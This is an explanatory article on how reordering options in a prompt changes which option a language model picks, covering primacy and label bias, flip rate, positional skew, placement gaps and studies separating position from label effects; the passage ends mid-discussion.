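# How the order of options affects what a language model chooses

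## How a language model picks from a list

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and produces, piece by piece, words that are likely to follow it. People also use language models to make choices, by listing options in the prompt and asking for one. Reordering the options can change which one the model picks, even though it normally doesn't change the question. An *order effect* is any change in the choice that comes only from reordering the options.

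A school science question makes a simple case. The version here adapts an example from Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Intepretability in Large Language Models*:

```
George rubs his hands together to warm them up.
Which surface makes the most heat? Reply with one letter.

A. wet skin
B. dry skin
C. skin with lotion
D. skin with palm oil
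```

Suppose a model replies B, dry skin, which is correct. Now someone reverses the list and leaves everything else alone:

```
A. skin with palm oil
B. skin with lotion
C. dry skin
D. wet skin
```

Dry skin is now option C, so a model that chose only by the meaning of the options would reply C. Suppose this model replies A instead. Its answer has gone from right to wrong, although only the order of the options has changed. The model and its figures below are made up.

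### Tokens, probabilities and log-odds

Language models work in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025, *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*).

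For a list with the letters A to D, only four of those tokens matter. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, keep the logits of the letters in use, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and compute the probability of option *k* out of *K* as

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where *z* stands for the logit of each option's letter. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. For the imaginary model, the two lists might come out like this:

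| Option | Letter, first list | Logit | Probability | Letter, reversed list | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet skin | A | 2.0 | 34% | D | 0.0 | 6% |
| dry skin | B | 2.5 | 56% | C | 1.5 | 29% |
| skin with lotion | C | 0.0 | 5% | B | 1.0 | 17% |
| skin with palm oil | D | 0.0 | 5% | A | 2.0 | 47% |

Studies of order effects often use log-odds instead of percentages. The odds of one option against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels their shared denominator, so the log-odds between two options equal the difference between their logits. In the first list, the logit for dry skin is 2.5 higher than the logit for palm oil. Since *e* to the power 2.5 is about 12.2, the odds are 12.2 to 1, and dry skin gets 12.2/13.2, or 92%, of their combined probability.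 After the reversal, the difference is −0.5, and dry skin's share is 38%.

The same change in log-odds changes a probability less when that probability is near 0% or 100%. Adding one unit of log-odds raises an option's probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%.

### Three ways to obtain an answer

The quickest method is to read the probabilities of the option labels without having the model write anything. The researcher submits the prompt and takes the letter with the highest next-token probability, a procedure that Ok, Park and Lee (2026) call the first-token readout in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. It takes one pass through the model and gives a probability for every option. The researcher needs access to those probabilities, which are available to anyone who runs an open model, but commercial services may provide only some of them. For example, *MORABLES* (2025), a test of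 moral reasoning with fables, mentions an OpenAI interface that returns the twenty most likely tokens. Letters suit the method because each is one token, whereas Geuter and colleagues point out that a number takes one pass for each digit and another to mark its end.

A model's choice can be determined from the text of the options, without using their labels. *JET* (2026) scores each option by computing the probability of every token in its text, given the question and the preceding tokens. Each probability is calculated over the model's whole vocabulary rather than over four letters.

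Most users see a written answer instead. The model produces a token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and repeats. It may take the most likely token every time (*greedy decoding*) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Someone must then work out which option the text picks. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual methods as pattern matching, which needs new rules for each model's style of reply, and a second, stronger language model, which costs money and is hard to reproduce. Wang, Hu and colleagues instead trained a small classifier. It had to recognise refusals, "I don't know" and claims that no option was correct, because a written answer can fall outside the list, whereas a readout limited to four letters always returns one of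 them.

In the remaining method, called *chain of thought*, the model reasons in writing before it chooses. Its final choice depends on both the prompt and everything it has written. Geuter and colleagues combine this with the label readout. When the first readout shows low confidence, the underlying language model writes a short chain of thought, at most 512 tokens for most of their models. The system then adds this reasoning to the prompt, reads the letter probabilities again, and averages the new log-probabilities with the old ones.

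These methods can give different results even for the same model and list. If the model replies with a bare letter and the temperature is 0, the written answer is the most likely label, as *MORABLES* notes. At higher temperatures, the two can differ. In the reversed list, palm oil is the most likely answer at 47%, so more than half of all random draws would give a different answer. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) accordingly treats token probabilities as an approximation of how often each answer would appear if someone sent the same prompt many times.

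Another source of disagreement is that the first token may not be an answer. Cappelletti and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the reply opens with some other word, as in "I believe the answer is A", and the readout compares four letters that the model was not about to write. In the second, the reply opens with a letter that is not a choice, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only the English article. This hardly ever happens with B, C or D, so in a carelessly designed experiment it could look like a bias towards the first option. Wang and colleagues found the first case in models that are now old. Llama 2 began its replies with a space, and Gemma mostly repeated "Answer:" before giving a letter.

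Written reasoning can also change the model's preference, because the text the model produces becomes part of its input. A label probability measured before the reasoning and an answer given after it are therefore responses to different prompts, and an order effect in one may not appear in the other.

### Position, label and content

Each option in the sample prompt has three properties that are easy to confuse. Its *content* is its text, such as "dry skin", which stays the same when the list is reversed. Its *position* is its place in the list, so "dry skin" is second in the original and third after the reversal. Its *label* is the letter beside it, B in the original and C after the reversal. In an ordinary lettered list, the label changes with the position because the order determines which letter each option gets, as *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) observes.

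The model may therefore have answered A to the reversed list because it favours the first position, the letter A, or palm oil itself. A preference for palm oil is unlikely, because palm oil got only 5% in the first list. But the two lists cannot separate the effect of position from that of the letter, because A came first in both. Testing them separately would require changing the letters independently of the positions, for instance by lettering the list D, C, B, A from top to bottom.

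Ok and colleagues ask each question under every rotation of its options, moving the last option to the top each time. They treat two answers as the same if the chosen content is the same, even though its letter changes with each rotation. If a model answers "A" every time, they count that as a change, because "A" is a different option in each rotation. Their two main measures follow from this rule: the flip rate, which is how often the chosen content changes with the order, and the positional skew, which is how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the positions.

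None of this applies when the order carries meaning. An option such as "both of the above" refers to different options depending on where it appears, so a model may be right to change its answer when that option moves.

### Primacy and recency

*Primacy* is a tendency to choose the first options in a list, and *recency* is a tendency to choose the last. The table above shows primacy, since the top option gets at least 34% under either order and the bottom option gets 5% or 6%. The terms are clear enough with four options, but a list of forty needs a rule for which options count as first or last. In *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, Guo and Vosoughi (2024) record primacy when the first third of the list gets more than 40% of a model's answers, and recency when the last third does. One model can show both under this rule. In machine learning, *recency* can also mean giving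 more weight to newer events or newer training data, but Mina and colleagues set that sense aside because it has nothing to do with position in a list.

Both words come from psychology. People tend to remember the beginning and end of a series better than its middle, which is called the *serial position effect*. Guo and Vosoughi list fading attention, rehearsal strategies and the dynamics of memory systems as proposed explanations. A closer parallel is the effect of *response order* in surveys, where the share of people who choose an answer depends on its position. Mina and colleagues cite earlier work on people's tendency to favour the first option, including Matthews in 1927 and Cronbach in 1950. The effects in language models may have different causes, however. A person recalling a list of words can no longer see it, whereas a language model still has the whole list in its prompt when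 it chooses, and it has no obvious counterpart to rehearsal. Many models also have a constraint that survey respondents do not, *causal attention*, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it.

### Where lists occur

Multiple-choice tests are the most familiar example of a model picking from a list. Developers rank models by how often they select the correct option, and Ok and colleagues observe that this assumes the choice depends on an option's content, not its position. In a paired judgment, a researcher shows a model two texts, often replies from two other models, and asks which is better. Often there is no correct answer to check against. *Agents*, which are models that carry out a task in steps by operating software, also choose from lists. Before each step, an agent may have to pick one tool from many, and Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Order Sensitivity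 in Decision Models* that there can be thousands to choose from.

A newer kind of model, the *decision model*, returns a probability for each listed option in a single pass and writes no text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) presented one in September 2026, TypeSafe's Jev. Almeida called it a "System One model", but Willison, in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026), preferred "decision model", as do Liu and colleagues. Jev takes a text or a data record and answers yes/no questions, chooses among given options, or gives ratings on a scale. In a sample request from *What is Jev?* (Jevals, 2026), the record is a customer's complaint about a failed payout, and the options are the billing, technical, account and sales teams. Jev returned 0.97 for billing. In October, OpenAI made a similar service generally available. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions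 API* (OpenAI, 2026) lists its uses as classifying inputs, routing requests and choosing the next action.

A decision model can be an ordinary language model with a label readout. Geuter and colleagues build theirs this way, using letters for up to sixteen options. Liu and colleagues' baseline model instead compares the network's internal state at a final read-out token with its state at the end of each option, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. This readout cannot introduce a preference for the token "A", but it can still introduce a preference for a position.

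Liu and colleagues argue that order matters more here than in a chat. Other software acts on the decision without a person checking it, and the program that supplies the options also sets their order, which may change between calls. Hiring would be a serious case. Willison hoped nobody would use Jev to rank job applicants, since a bare number can hide bias and comes with no explanation. Willison was concerned about bias in general, which could include favoring applicants for their place in the list when several appear in the same prompt.

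## Measuring an order effect

A test normally presents each question's options in only one order, so the score can't show whether that order affected the model's answers. For example, on a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that always answers A scores 40% if A is correct for 40 questions and 100% if A is correct for all of them. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

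The small models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) chose the first letter about 95% of the time, whatever the options contained. A weaker bias is easier to miss. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers. Its accuracy of 84% on 50 questions looked normal, but it had answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although each letter was probably correct about equally often. Counts like these are evidence of a bias only if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. If D had been correct for 22 of the 50 questions, a perfect model could have produced the same counts. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues decided against plain counts for this reason in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023).

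### Rotating the options

A better test is to ask each question with its options in several orders. Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so researchers often use a small *balanced set of orders*, in which every option appears in every position equally often. The rotations of the list are one such set, with only as many orders as there are options. A model that always answers A scores exactly 25% across the four rotations of a four-option list, wherever the correct answers were originally.

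Ok and colleagues give an example from a test of school science, which asks what type of energy a radiator gives off. They put it to Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters:

| Order | A | B | C | D | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | heat | light | solar | electrical | A, heat |
| First rotation | electrical | heat | light | solar | A, electrical |
| Second rotation | solar | electrical | heat | light | A, solar |
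| Third rotation | light | solar | electrical | heat | A, light |

The model was right in the original order and wrong in the other three, so the usual test would have recorded a correct answer. In the three rotated lists, heat received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the option at A received 56%, 56% and 68%. The other two options received almost nothing, so "electrical" got 56% when it was first and close to zero when it was second or third. The model could use the content to rule out the wrong options lower in the list, but not the one at A.

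### Flip rate and positional skew

The *flip rate* of Ok and colleagues is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes at least once across the rotations. Liu and colleagues instead count the pairs of orders in which the model's choices differ, and the two figures can be far apart. If a model chooses heat in three of the four orders and light in the fourth, Ok and colleagues would count the whole question as a flip. Liu and colleagues would count it as half, because the choices differ in three of the six possible pairs.

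The flip rate does not show where the changing answers go. For that, Ok and colleagues take only the questions that flip, pool their answers, and work out what share falls on each position. The *positional skew* is the standard deviation of these shares:

$$\text{skew} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K}\left(g_r - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2}$$

Here *K* is the number of options and *gᵣ* is the share of the flipping questions' answers at position *r*. The skew is zero if those answers are spread evenly across the positions. With four options, it reaches its maximum of 0.433 when all the answers fall on one letter, as they do for the radiator question. Neither measure requires knowing the correct answers.

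Many studies instead report a single score based on all of a model's answers. One, the *pooled SD*, is the standard deviation, across positions, of the share of answers at each position. Ok and colleagues proved that, over a balanced set of orders, it equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew.

The proof rests on what happens to a question whose answer never changes. If a model chooses "heat" under every rotation, and the rotations put "heat" at each position once, its answers are one A, one B, one C and one D. Stable questions therefore always spread their answers evenly, whether the model is right or wrong. Let *F* be the flip rate and *f* the share of all answers at a position. The stable questions make up 1 − *F* of the total and contribute an even share, while the flipping questions contribute *g*:

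$$f_r = (1-F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F\,g_r$$

Subtracting 1/*K* from both sides gives

$$f_r - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g_r - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Pooling the answers shrinks every deviation from an even spread to *F* times its size among the flipping questions, so the pooled standard deviation is *F* times the skew.

Two invented models show why the product can mislead:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
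| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Answers of flipping questions (A / B / C / D) | 55 / 15 / 15 / 15% | 85 / 5 / 5 / 5% |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.346 |
| All answers (A / B / C / D) | 37 / 21 / 21 / 21% | 37 / 21 / 21 / 21% |
| Pooled SD | 0.069 | 0.069 |

For Model X, the deviations from 25% are 0.30 once and −0.10 three times. Their squares average 0.03, whose square root is 0.173, and multiplying by 0.40 gives 0.069. Model Y has half the flip rate and twice the skew, so it gets the same score. The order decides twice as many of Model X's answers as Model Y's, but Model X gives each letter as often as Model Y does, so no calculation on those totals could tell the two models apart.

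In a similar case with real models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, had nearly the same pooled SD, but one had a higher flip rate and the other a greater skew. This difference affects the choice of remedy, because Ok and colleagues found that correcting for a model's bias towards certain letters mainly lowers the skew, whereas combining its answers from two option orders mainly lowers the flip rate.

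The identity holds only for balanced orders. If an option comes first in three of four randomly drawn orders, even a model with a stable preference for that option's content will answer A most of the time. With random sets of four orders, the pooled SD typically differed from the product by about a sixth.

### What the two factors track

Ok and colleagues measured both factors for 41 open models on 12 tests with two, four or ten options, though not every model was run on every test. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites. The skew was only weakly related to accuracy, at −0.33.

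Some of the link between flips and accuracy is arithmetic. The answers to a flipping question cannot all be correct, so every flipping question has at least one wrong answer. If *A* is a model's accuracy over all rotations, the model gives *K*(1 − *A*) wrong answers per question on average, and its flip rate cannot be higher than that. With four options and 90% accuracy, at most 40% of questions can flip. This limit could account for the whole correlation on the two-option tests. With four options, however, it does not restrict the flip rate once accuracy is 75% or lower, and there the correlation was still −0.88. The correlation also remained at −0.94 when Ok and colleagues measured accuracy on one group of questions and flips on another.

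Within a test, flips were more common on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. Ok and colleagues compared flipping and stable questions by the gap between those two probabilities in the original order. In a random pair with one question of each kind, the flipping question had the smaller gap about 85% of the time (an *AUC* of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance). Difficulty alone does not explain this, because among questions that a model got wrong under every order, the gap still separated those with a changing wrong answer from those with a fixed one, with an AUC of 0.76. The result fits the log-odds picture, in which an advantage for A reverses a choice only if it exceeds the lead of the option with better content. But Ok and colleagues measured an association and leave open whether a model's uncertainty causes its flips.

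The skew was related to the *label prior*, the probability a model tends to give each letter regardless of the option's content. Ok and colleagues estimated this prior on 5% of the questions and measured the skew on the rest. Models with a more uneven prior had a larger skew, and the changing answers tended to fall on the letters the prior favoured. On four-option tests, the prior and the skew had a typical cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When the researchers assigned the prior's values to the wrong letters, the similarity dropped to −0.10. Because A was always the first option, this prior may include a preference for the first position.

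### Accuracy at each position

Other measures use the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues introduced *RStd*, the standard deviation of recall across the option letters. A letter's recall is the share of questions the model gets right when the correct answer is at that letter. A model that always answers A has recalls of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and an RStd of 43.3 points, even on a test where A is usually correct.

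With a single order, though, the recall for each position comes from a different group of questions, and one group may be harder. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had models score one option at a time from 0 to 100, so that no option had a position. GPT-4.1 mini still had an RStd of 3.2 points on MMLU, a test covering 57 school and professional subjects. In 41 of the questions, the correct answer was an option such as "all of the above", which a model cannot judge without seeing the others, and 37 of those answers were at D. Excluding such questions raised accuracy at D from 77.4% to 82.6%.

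Computing RStd over rotations removes this problem, because every question then contributes once to the recall for each position. Ok and colleagues show that this balanced RStd is also a product, the flip rate times the standard deviation, across positions, of accuracy on the flipping questions. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its flip rate on MMLU hardly changed, from 54.7% to 53.3%, but its balanced RStd fell from 5.56 to 0.81 points. Dividing by the flip rate gives a standard deviation of about 10 points without reasoning and 1.5 with it. The model's answers still changed with the order on more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on those questions depended much less on the correct answer's position.

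To measure the *placement gap*, researchers put every correct answer at A, then every correct answer at B, and so on, and subtract the lowest accuracy from the highest. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% on MMLU with the correct answers at A and 41.2% with them at D, a gap of 27 points. In the original order, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat LLaMA-30B by 67.2% to 53.1%, but with all correct answers at A, LLaMA-30B led by 68.2% to 65.3%. Gaps in newer models are often smaller. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured gaps of 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2 when the models answered MMLU questions directly, without sample questions.

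Over rotations, the placement gap cannot exceed the flip rate, since a stable answer is either right at every position or wrong at every position. But the gap can be much smaller. Ok and colleagues construct a question for which the model's answer alternates between the first and second options as the list rotates. If the first option is correct, the model is right when that option is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D, which is the largest possible gap. If the third option is correct, the model is always wrong and the gap is zero. The flip rate and the skew are the same in both cases.

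The four placement accuracies can also show whether a model uses content at all. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) points out that if a model ignores content, its accuracy at each position is just the share of answers that position attracts, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. Any excess comes from content. The experiment used 400 legal questions but showed the models only the options. Nova Pro favoured some positions and gained nothing from the content, while GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias and gained the most. A model with little position bias can therefore still exploit clues in the wording of the options, which shuffling does not remove.

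### Worst-case accuracy and stable errors

Accuracy averaged over orders doesn't show how dependable each answer is. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, note that a model with an average accuracy of 50% may be right on half of the questions under every order, or on every question under half of the orders. They proposed *worst-case accuracy*, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under all the orders tested. It is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second. An earlier version of this measure, in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), required a correct answer in both the original order and a shuffled one.

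Liu and colleagues applied the stricter measure to ten decision models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, the models' worst-case accuracy was between 36% and 87% of their average accuracy.

Worst-case accuracy depends on how many orders a researcher tries, because each new order is another chance for the model to fail. Liu and colleagues test as many orders as there are options, so longer lists get more trials. On four-option science questions, their own 1.7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 85.0% and a worst case of 80.1%. On CLINC150, which sorts users' requests into 151 categories, its average was 89.6% and its worst case was 78.8%, a drop about twice as large. Yet two orders gave different answers only 4.3% of the time on CLINC150, compared with 6.4% on the science questions. Much of the larger drop may therefore come from having 151 chances to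 fail instead of four. Both measures are useful, but only the rate at which two orders give different answers can be compared across lists of different lengths.

A model can give the same wrong answer under every order. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a decision model, reports an average accuracy of 41.6% on questions whose answers changed with the order and 78.6% on the rest. The answers that changed were clearly less reliable, but an answer that stays the same is either always right or always wrong, so the model must have been wrong every time on about 21% of the questions with stable answers. For another decision model, *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) classifies 270 questions by whether the answers were correct. It reports that 31% were right under some orders and wrong under others, and 14% were wrong under all of them. The 14% can include questions on which the model switched between wrong options,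 which Ok and colleagues would count as flips.

Eliminating flips can even make a model much less accurate. In one of Hanna and Feng's experiments, GPT-4.1 mini answered in its own words without seeing the options, and a program then selected the option whose text matched best. The order could not affect the result, so the flip rate was zero, but accuracy on MMLU was 46.7%, compared with 81.8% when the model chose a letter. Ok and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. When they combined answers from two orders, they removed some flips by settling on a wrong option.

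### How many orders are enough

Rotations miss some flips. Ok and colleagues ran some of their models under all 24 orders of four options and found an average flip rate of 47%, compared with 38% under the four rotations. For about one in ten questions where the answer stayed the same under the rotations, it changed under another balanced set of four orders. The rotations still gave almost the same ranking of models as the full set, so they are good for comparing models, but their flip rates are lower bounds.

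Testing only two orders is a much weaker way to measure an order effect. Goliakova and colleagues tested ten models with fewer than ten billion parameters under every possible order, then checked how well smaller sets of orders predicted the full flip rates. Rotations accounted for 95% of the variation, the original order and its reverse for 83%, and two random orders for only 48%. Two orders also miss more unstable questions when the list of options is longer. In *Maya a1*, two random orders identified 77% of the unstable questions with three options but only 48% of those with twelve. Using four orders raised the figure for twelve options to 82%.

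Some models change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, and testing more orders does not remove this source of error. Ok and colleagues avoid it with open models by always taking the most likely letter. They could not do this with three closed OpenAI models, so they asked each MMLU question twice in its original order as well as once in every rotation. GPT-5.6 Terra had a flip rate of 11.6% over the four rotations, but its answer differed almost as often between two identical prompts (6.2% of the time) as between two different orders (6.7%). For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 1.7% and 1.6%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed (21.0%) than when the prompt was repeated (16.8%).

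## Telling position from label and content

Reordering an ordinary lettered list moves the option texts but leaves the letters in place, so a high flip rate or a skew towards A could come from the first position, the letter A, or both. Many researchers call the combined effect *selection bias* and its two parts *position bias* and *token bias* (or *label bias*).

Shuffling the options can separate a preference for content from a preference for position or label. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked 26 small models whether each of 885 statements was true. The options were "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer", lettered A to D. Thirteen of the models answered A almost every time, although "Yes" was correct for only about 5% of the statements. When the options were shuffled, 11 of the 13 still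 answered A, whatever text came with it, which suggests that they had not been answering A out of a habit of agreeing. They may have been choosing the first option they saw, or they may have favoured "A" because it is also a common English word, and the experiment fits both explanations.

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) had the same limitation. It tested models on teaching knowledge and moved each correct answer through all four positions. This showed that some models chose D too rarely, but not whether the cause was the letter D or the last position.

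### Crossing labels with positions

With two options, moving the labels independently of the positions takes four prompts. The table shows them for a shortened version of the question about warm hands, along with the answers of three imaginary models that each follow one simple rule:

| First line | Second line | Always picks the first line | Always picks A | Always picks dry skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
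| A. dry skin | B. wet skin | dry | dry | dry |
| A. wet skin | B. dry skin | wet | wet | dry |
| B. dry skin | A. wet skin | dry | wet | dry |
| B. wet skin | A. dry skin | wet | dry | dry |

The top two prompts are the ordinary test, which swaps only the texts. The model that picks the first line and the model that picks A answer these two prompts identically. Their answers differ only on the bottom two prompts, which also swap the letters.

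Real models rarely follow one rule this strictly, so researchers count answers. Across the four prompts, each line carries each letter and each text equally often. The share of answers that pick the first line therefore measures the effect of position, and the share that pick A measures the effect of the label. The share that pick "dry skin" reflects the *preference gap*, or how strongly the model favours one option's content once order is balanced. For four options, rotating the texts and the letters separately takes 16 prompts and puts every text in every position under every letter exactly once.

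A model may do less well when options are lettered out of order, such as C, A, D, B, because such lists are unusual. When Zheng and colleagues put the letters in random order, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. A test that varies letter and position independently can therefore change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

A simpler version reverses only the labels. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) did this with models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-v1.5-13B favoured the label A whether it was on the first option or the last, and did the same with 1 when the labels were digits. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed preferences for both labels and positions.

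### GPT-4 with letters and symbols

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran a fully crossed experiment on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Each prompt showed three sets of items, such as three sets of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. The researchers filled the sets at random, so across the whole experiment an unbiased model would choose the first option about half the time, and each label about half the time.

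They varied five features of the prompt, each with two versions, which gives 2⁵ = 32 conditions:

- the sets had letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, \*);
- the two options' labels came in the usual order or swapped;
- the two options' contents came in one order or the other;
- the question asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set;
- the prompt asked for an explanation or told GPT-4 not to give one.

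With 180 trios of sets, this made 5,760 prompts, of which 5,447 produced a usable answer. GPT-4 chose the first option in 63.21% of cases. When the options had letters, it chose B over C in 74.27%. (Another sentence in the paper gives 63.21% for B, apparently by mistake, since the separate figures for each wording of the question average about 74%.)

GPT-4 chose the first option much more often when the labels were symbols (73.35% of cases) than when they were letters (53.55%). Its preference for one label over another was weaker with symbols. It chose % over \* in only 54.16% of cases, far less often than it chose B over C.

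These averages make it possible to work out what happened in each arrangement, assuming that each produced about the same number of answers. Let *p* be the share of answers that went to the first option when it was called B, and *q* the share when it was called C. The average of *p* and *q* is the overall share for the first option. B wins either when it is first and GPT-4 picks the first option, or when it is second and GPT-4 picks the second. For letters, this gives

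$$\frac{p+q}{2}=0.5355, \qquad \frac{p+(1-q)}{2}=0.7427$$

so *p* is about 0.78 and *q* about 0.29. The same calculation for symbols completes the table:

| Labels | First option's share, usual label order (B or % first) | First option's share, swapped labels (C or \* first) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 78% | 29% |
| Symbols | 78% | 69% |

In the usual order, primacy appears equally strong with letters and symbols, but swapping the labels shows that the causes are different. With letters, most of GPT-4's answers moved with the label B to the second position, while with symbols most stayed with the first position.

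Brucks and Toubia suggest that GPT-4 relied more on the order of the options because the symbols gave it less reason to prefer one of them. Letters are common labels with a familiar order, and GPT-4 may have learned to favour B over C because B is the more common token. Brucks and Toubia cite similar earlier work, in which order mattered more when the options were labelled with less common letters, such as N, R and S, than with A, B and C.

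Position seems to have had a stronger effect with symbols than with letters. Converting the shares in the table to log-odds and averaging each row gives a push towards the first option of about 0.2 with letters and 1.0 with symbols. This calculation is rough because it uses pooled answers instead of GPT-4's own probabilities. Still, it suggests that position did not have the same force throughout, with a strong preference for B settling most choices and leaving few for position to tip. The reason for the difference is still unclear. Brucks and Toubia describe how the cues interact but say that they do not know why each one affects the model.

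The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-4 chose the first option in 70.36% of cases when asked for the closer set and 56.37% when asked for the farther one. It chose B in 79.68% and 68.60% of cases, respectively. This may be because the reference set was called A and came first, so B was closer to it in the alphabet and the first option was closer to it on the page. But that closeness alone would have led GPT-4 to favour C and the second option when asked for the farther set. It still favoured B and the first option, so most of the preference for B must have another source.

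Asking for an explanation lowered the first option's share from 67.87% to 58.28% and B's share from 78.76% to 69.50%. The most biased prompt used letters in their usual order and asked for the closer set, which is probably how many people would write it. B was the first option in that prompt, so the preferences for first position and for the label B favored the same answer, which GPT-4 chose in 91.67% of cases.

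A second experiment used single words instead of sets of five items. The task was easier, but GPT-4 still chose the first option in 64.29% of cases and B in 66.72%.

Other models did not show the same trade-off between labels and positions. Llama 3.1 chose B over C in 76.70% of cases and % over \* in 76.73%, so symbols did not weaken its label preference. With its most biased prompt, which used symbols, it chose %, the first option, in 99.44% of cases. GPT-3 had a stronger preference for % (77.15%) than for B (64.10%). A symbol that looks neutral to a person can therefore affect a model as much as a letter. Brucks and Toubia recommend averaging over the different versions of a prompt instead of searching for a neutral one.

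### Which matters more

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues concluded from two tests that labels were a main cause of selection bias and that positions mattered less. In the first test, they shuffled the letters, so that B, for example, could appear anywhere in the list. Any remaining difference in recall between letters should then come from the letters themselves. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, so any remaining imbalance should come from position.

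For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of recall (RStd) was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. On ARC, a test of school science, the figures were 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. Most of the 20 models in the study also became more balanced without letters, but LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B kept a clear imbalance. In two Llama 2 models, the imbalance grew slightly on two of the three tests, which could mean that their label and position preferences had been partly cancelling each other out.

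In the second test, removing the letters also changed how Zheng and colleagues obtained the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out an option in full. For the open models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' texts, adjusted for length, instead of the probabilities of the four letters. Some of the improvement may have come from this change in method rather than from removing the labels.

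*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) also found the evidence against position inconclusive. Shuffling whole option lines, letters included, changed the imbalance by very different amounts in different models. The study then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, and shuffled those. The models still favoured some symbols over others, and the size of the bias changed unpredictably.

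*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion from Zheng and colleagues. It gave models the options of Ukrainian legal questions without the questions, and moved the correct answer through all four positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy was 12.2% when the correct answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D.

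The study then kept each list in its published order and changed the labels from Latin letters to Cyrillic letters or digits. If Sonnet 4.6 had been avoiding the token "A", it should have chosen the first option more often under another label. Instead, the share hardly moved:

| Labels | Sonnet 4.6, first option | Sonnet 4.6, last option | Nova Pro, first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 9.2% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
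| Cyrillic letters | 9.8% | 47.7% | 14.7% |
| Digits | 9.0% | 31.0% | 18.2% |

Using digits as labels did make the bias toward the last option much weaker. The study describes the bias as "positional first and token-dependent second".

This test cannot fully separate position from label either. The Latin A, the Cyrillic А and the digit 1 are different tokens, but each is the first in its series and stood at the top of the list. A model that avoids the first label in any series would give the same results as one that avoids the first position. Zheng and colleagues had also tried other labels. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the RStd was 6.8 points with small letters, 3.8 with digits and 8.1 with capitals in brackets. They took the lack of a large reduction as support for a label preference, whereas the legal study took a similar result as evidence for position. Deciding between these readings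 requires a test that varies a label's place in the list independently of its rank in the series, as the reversed lists did for LLaVA.

In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten models each write 200 multiple-choice questions in each of five school subjects, with four options and one correct answer per question. When the options had letters, Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. The researchers then asked for the same kind of questions without letters.

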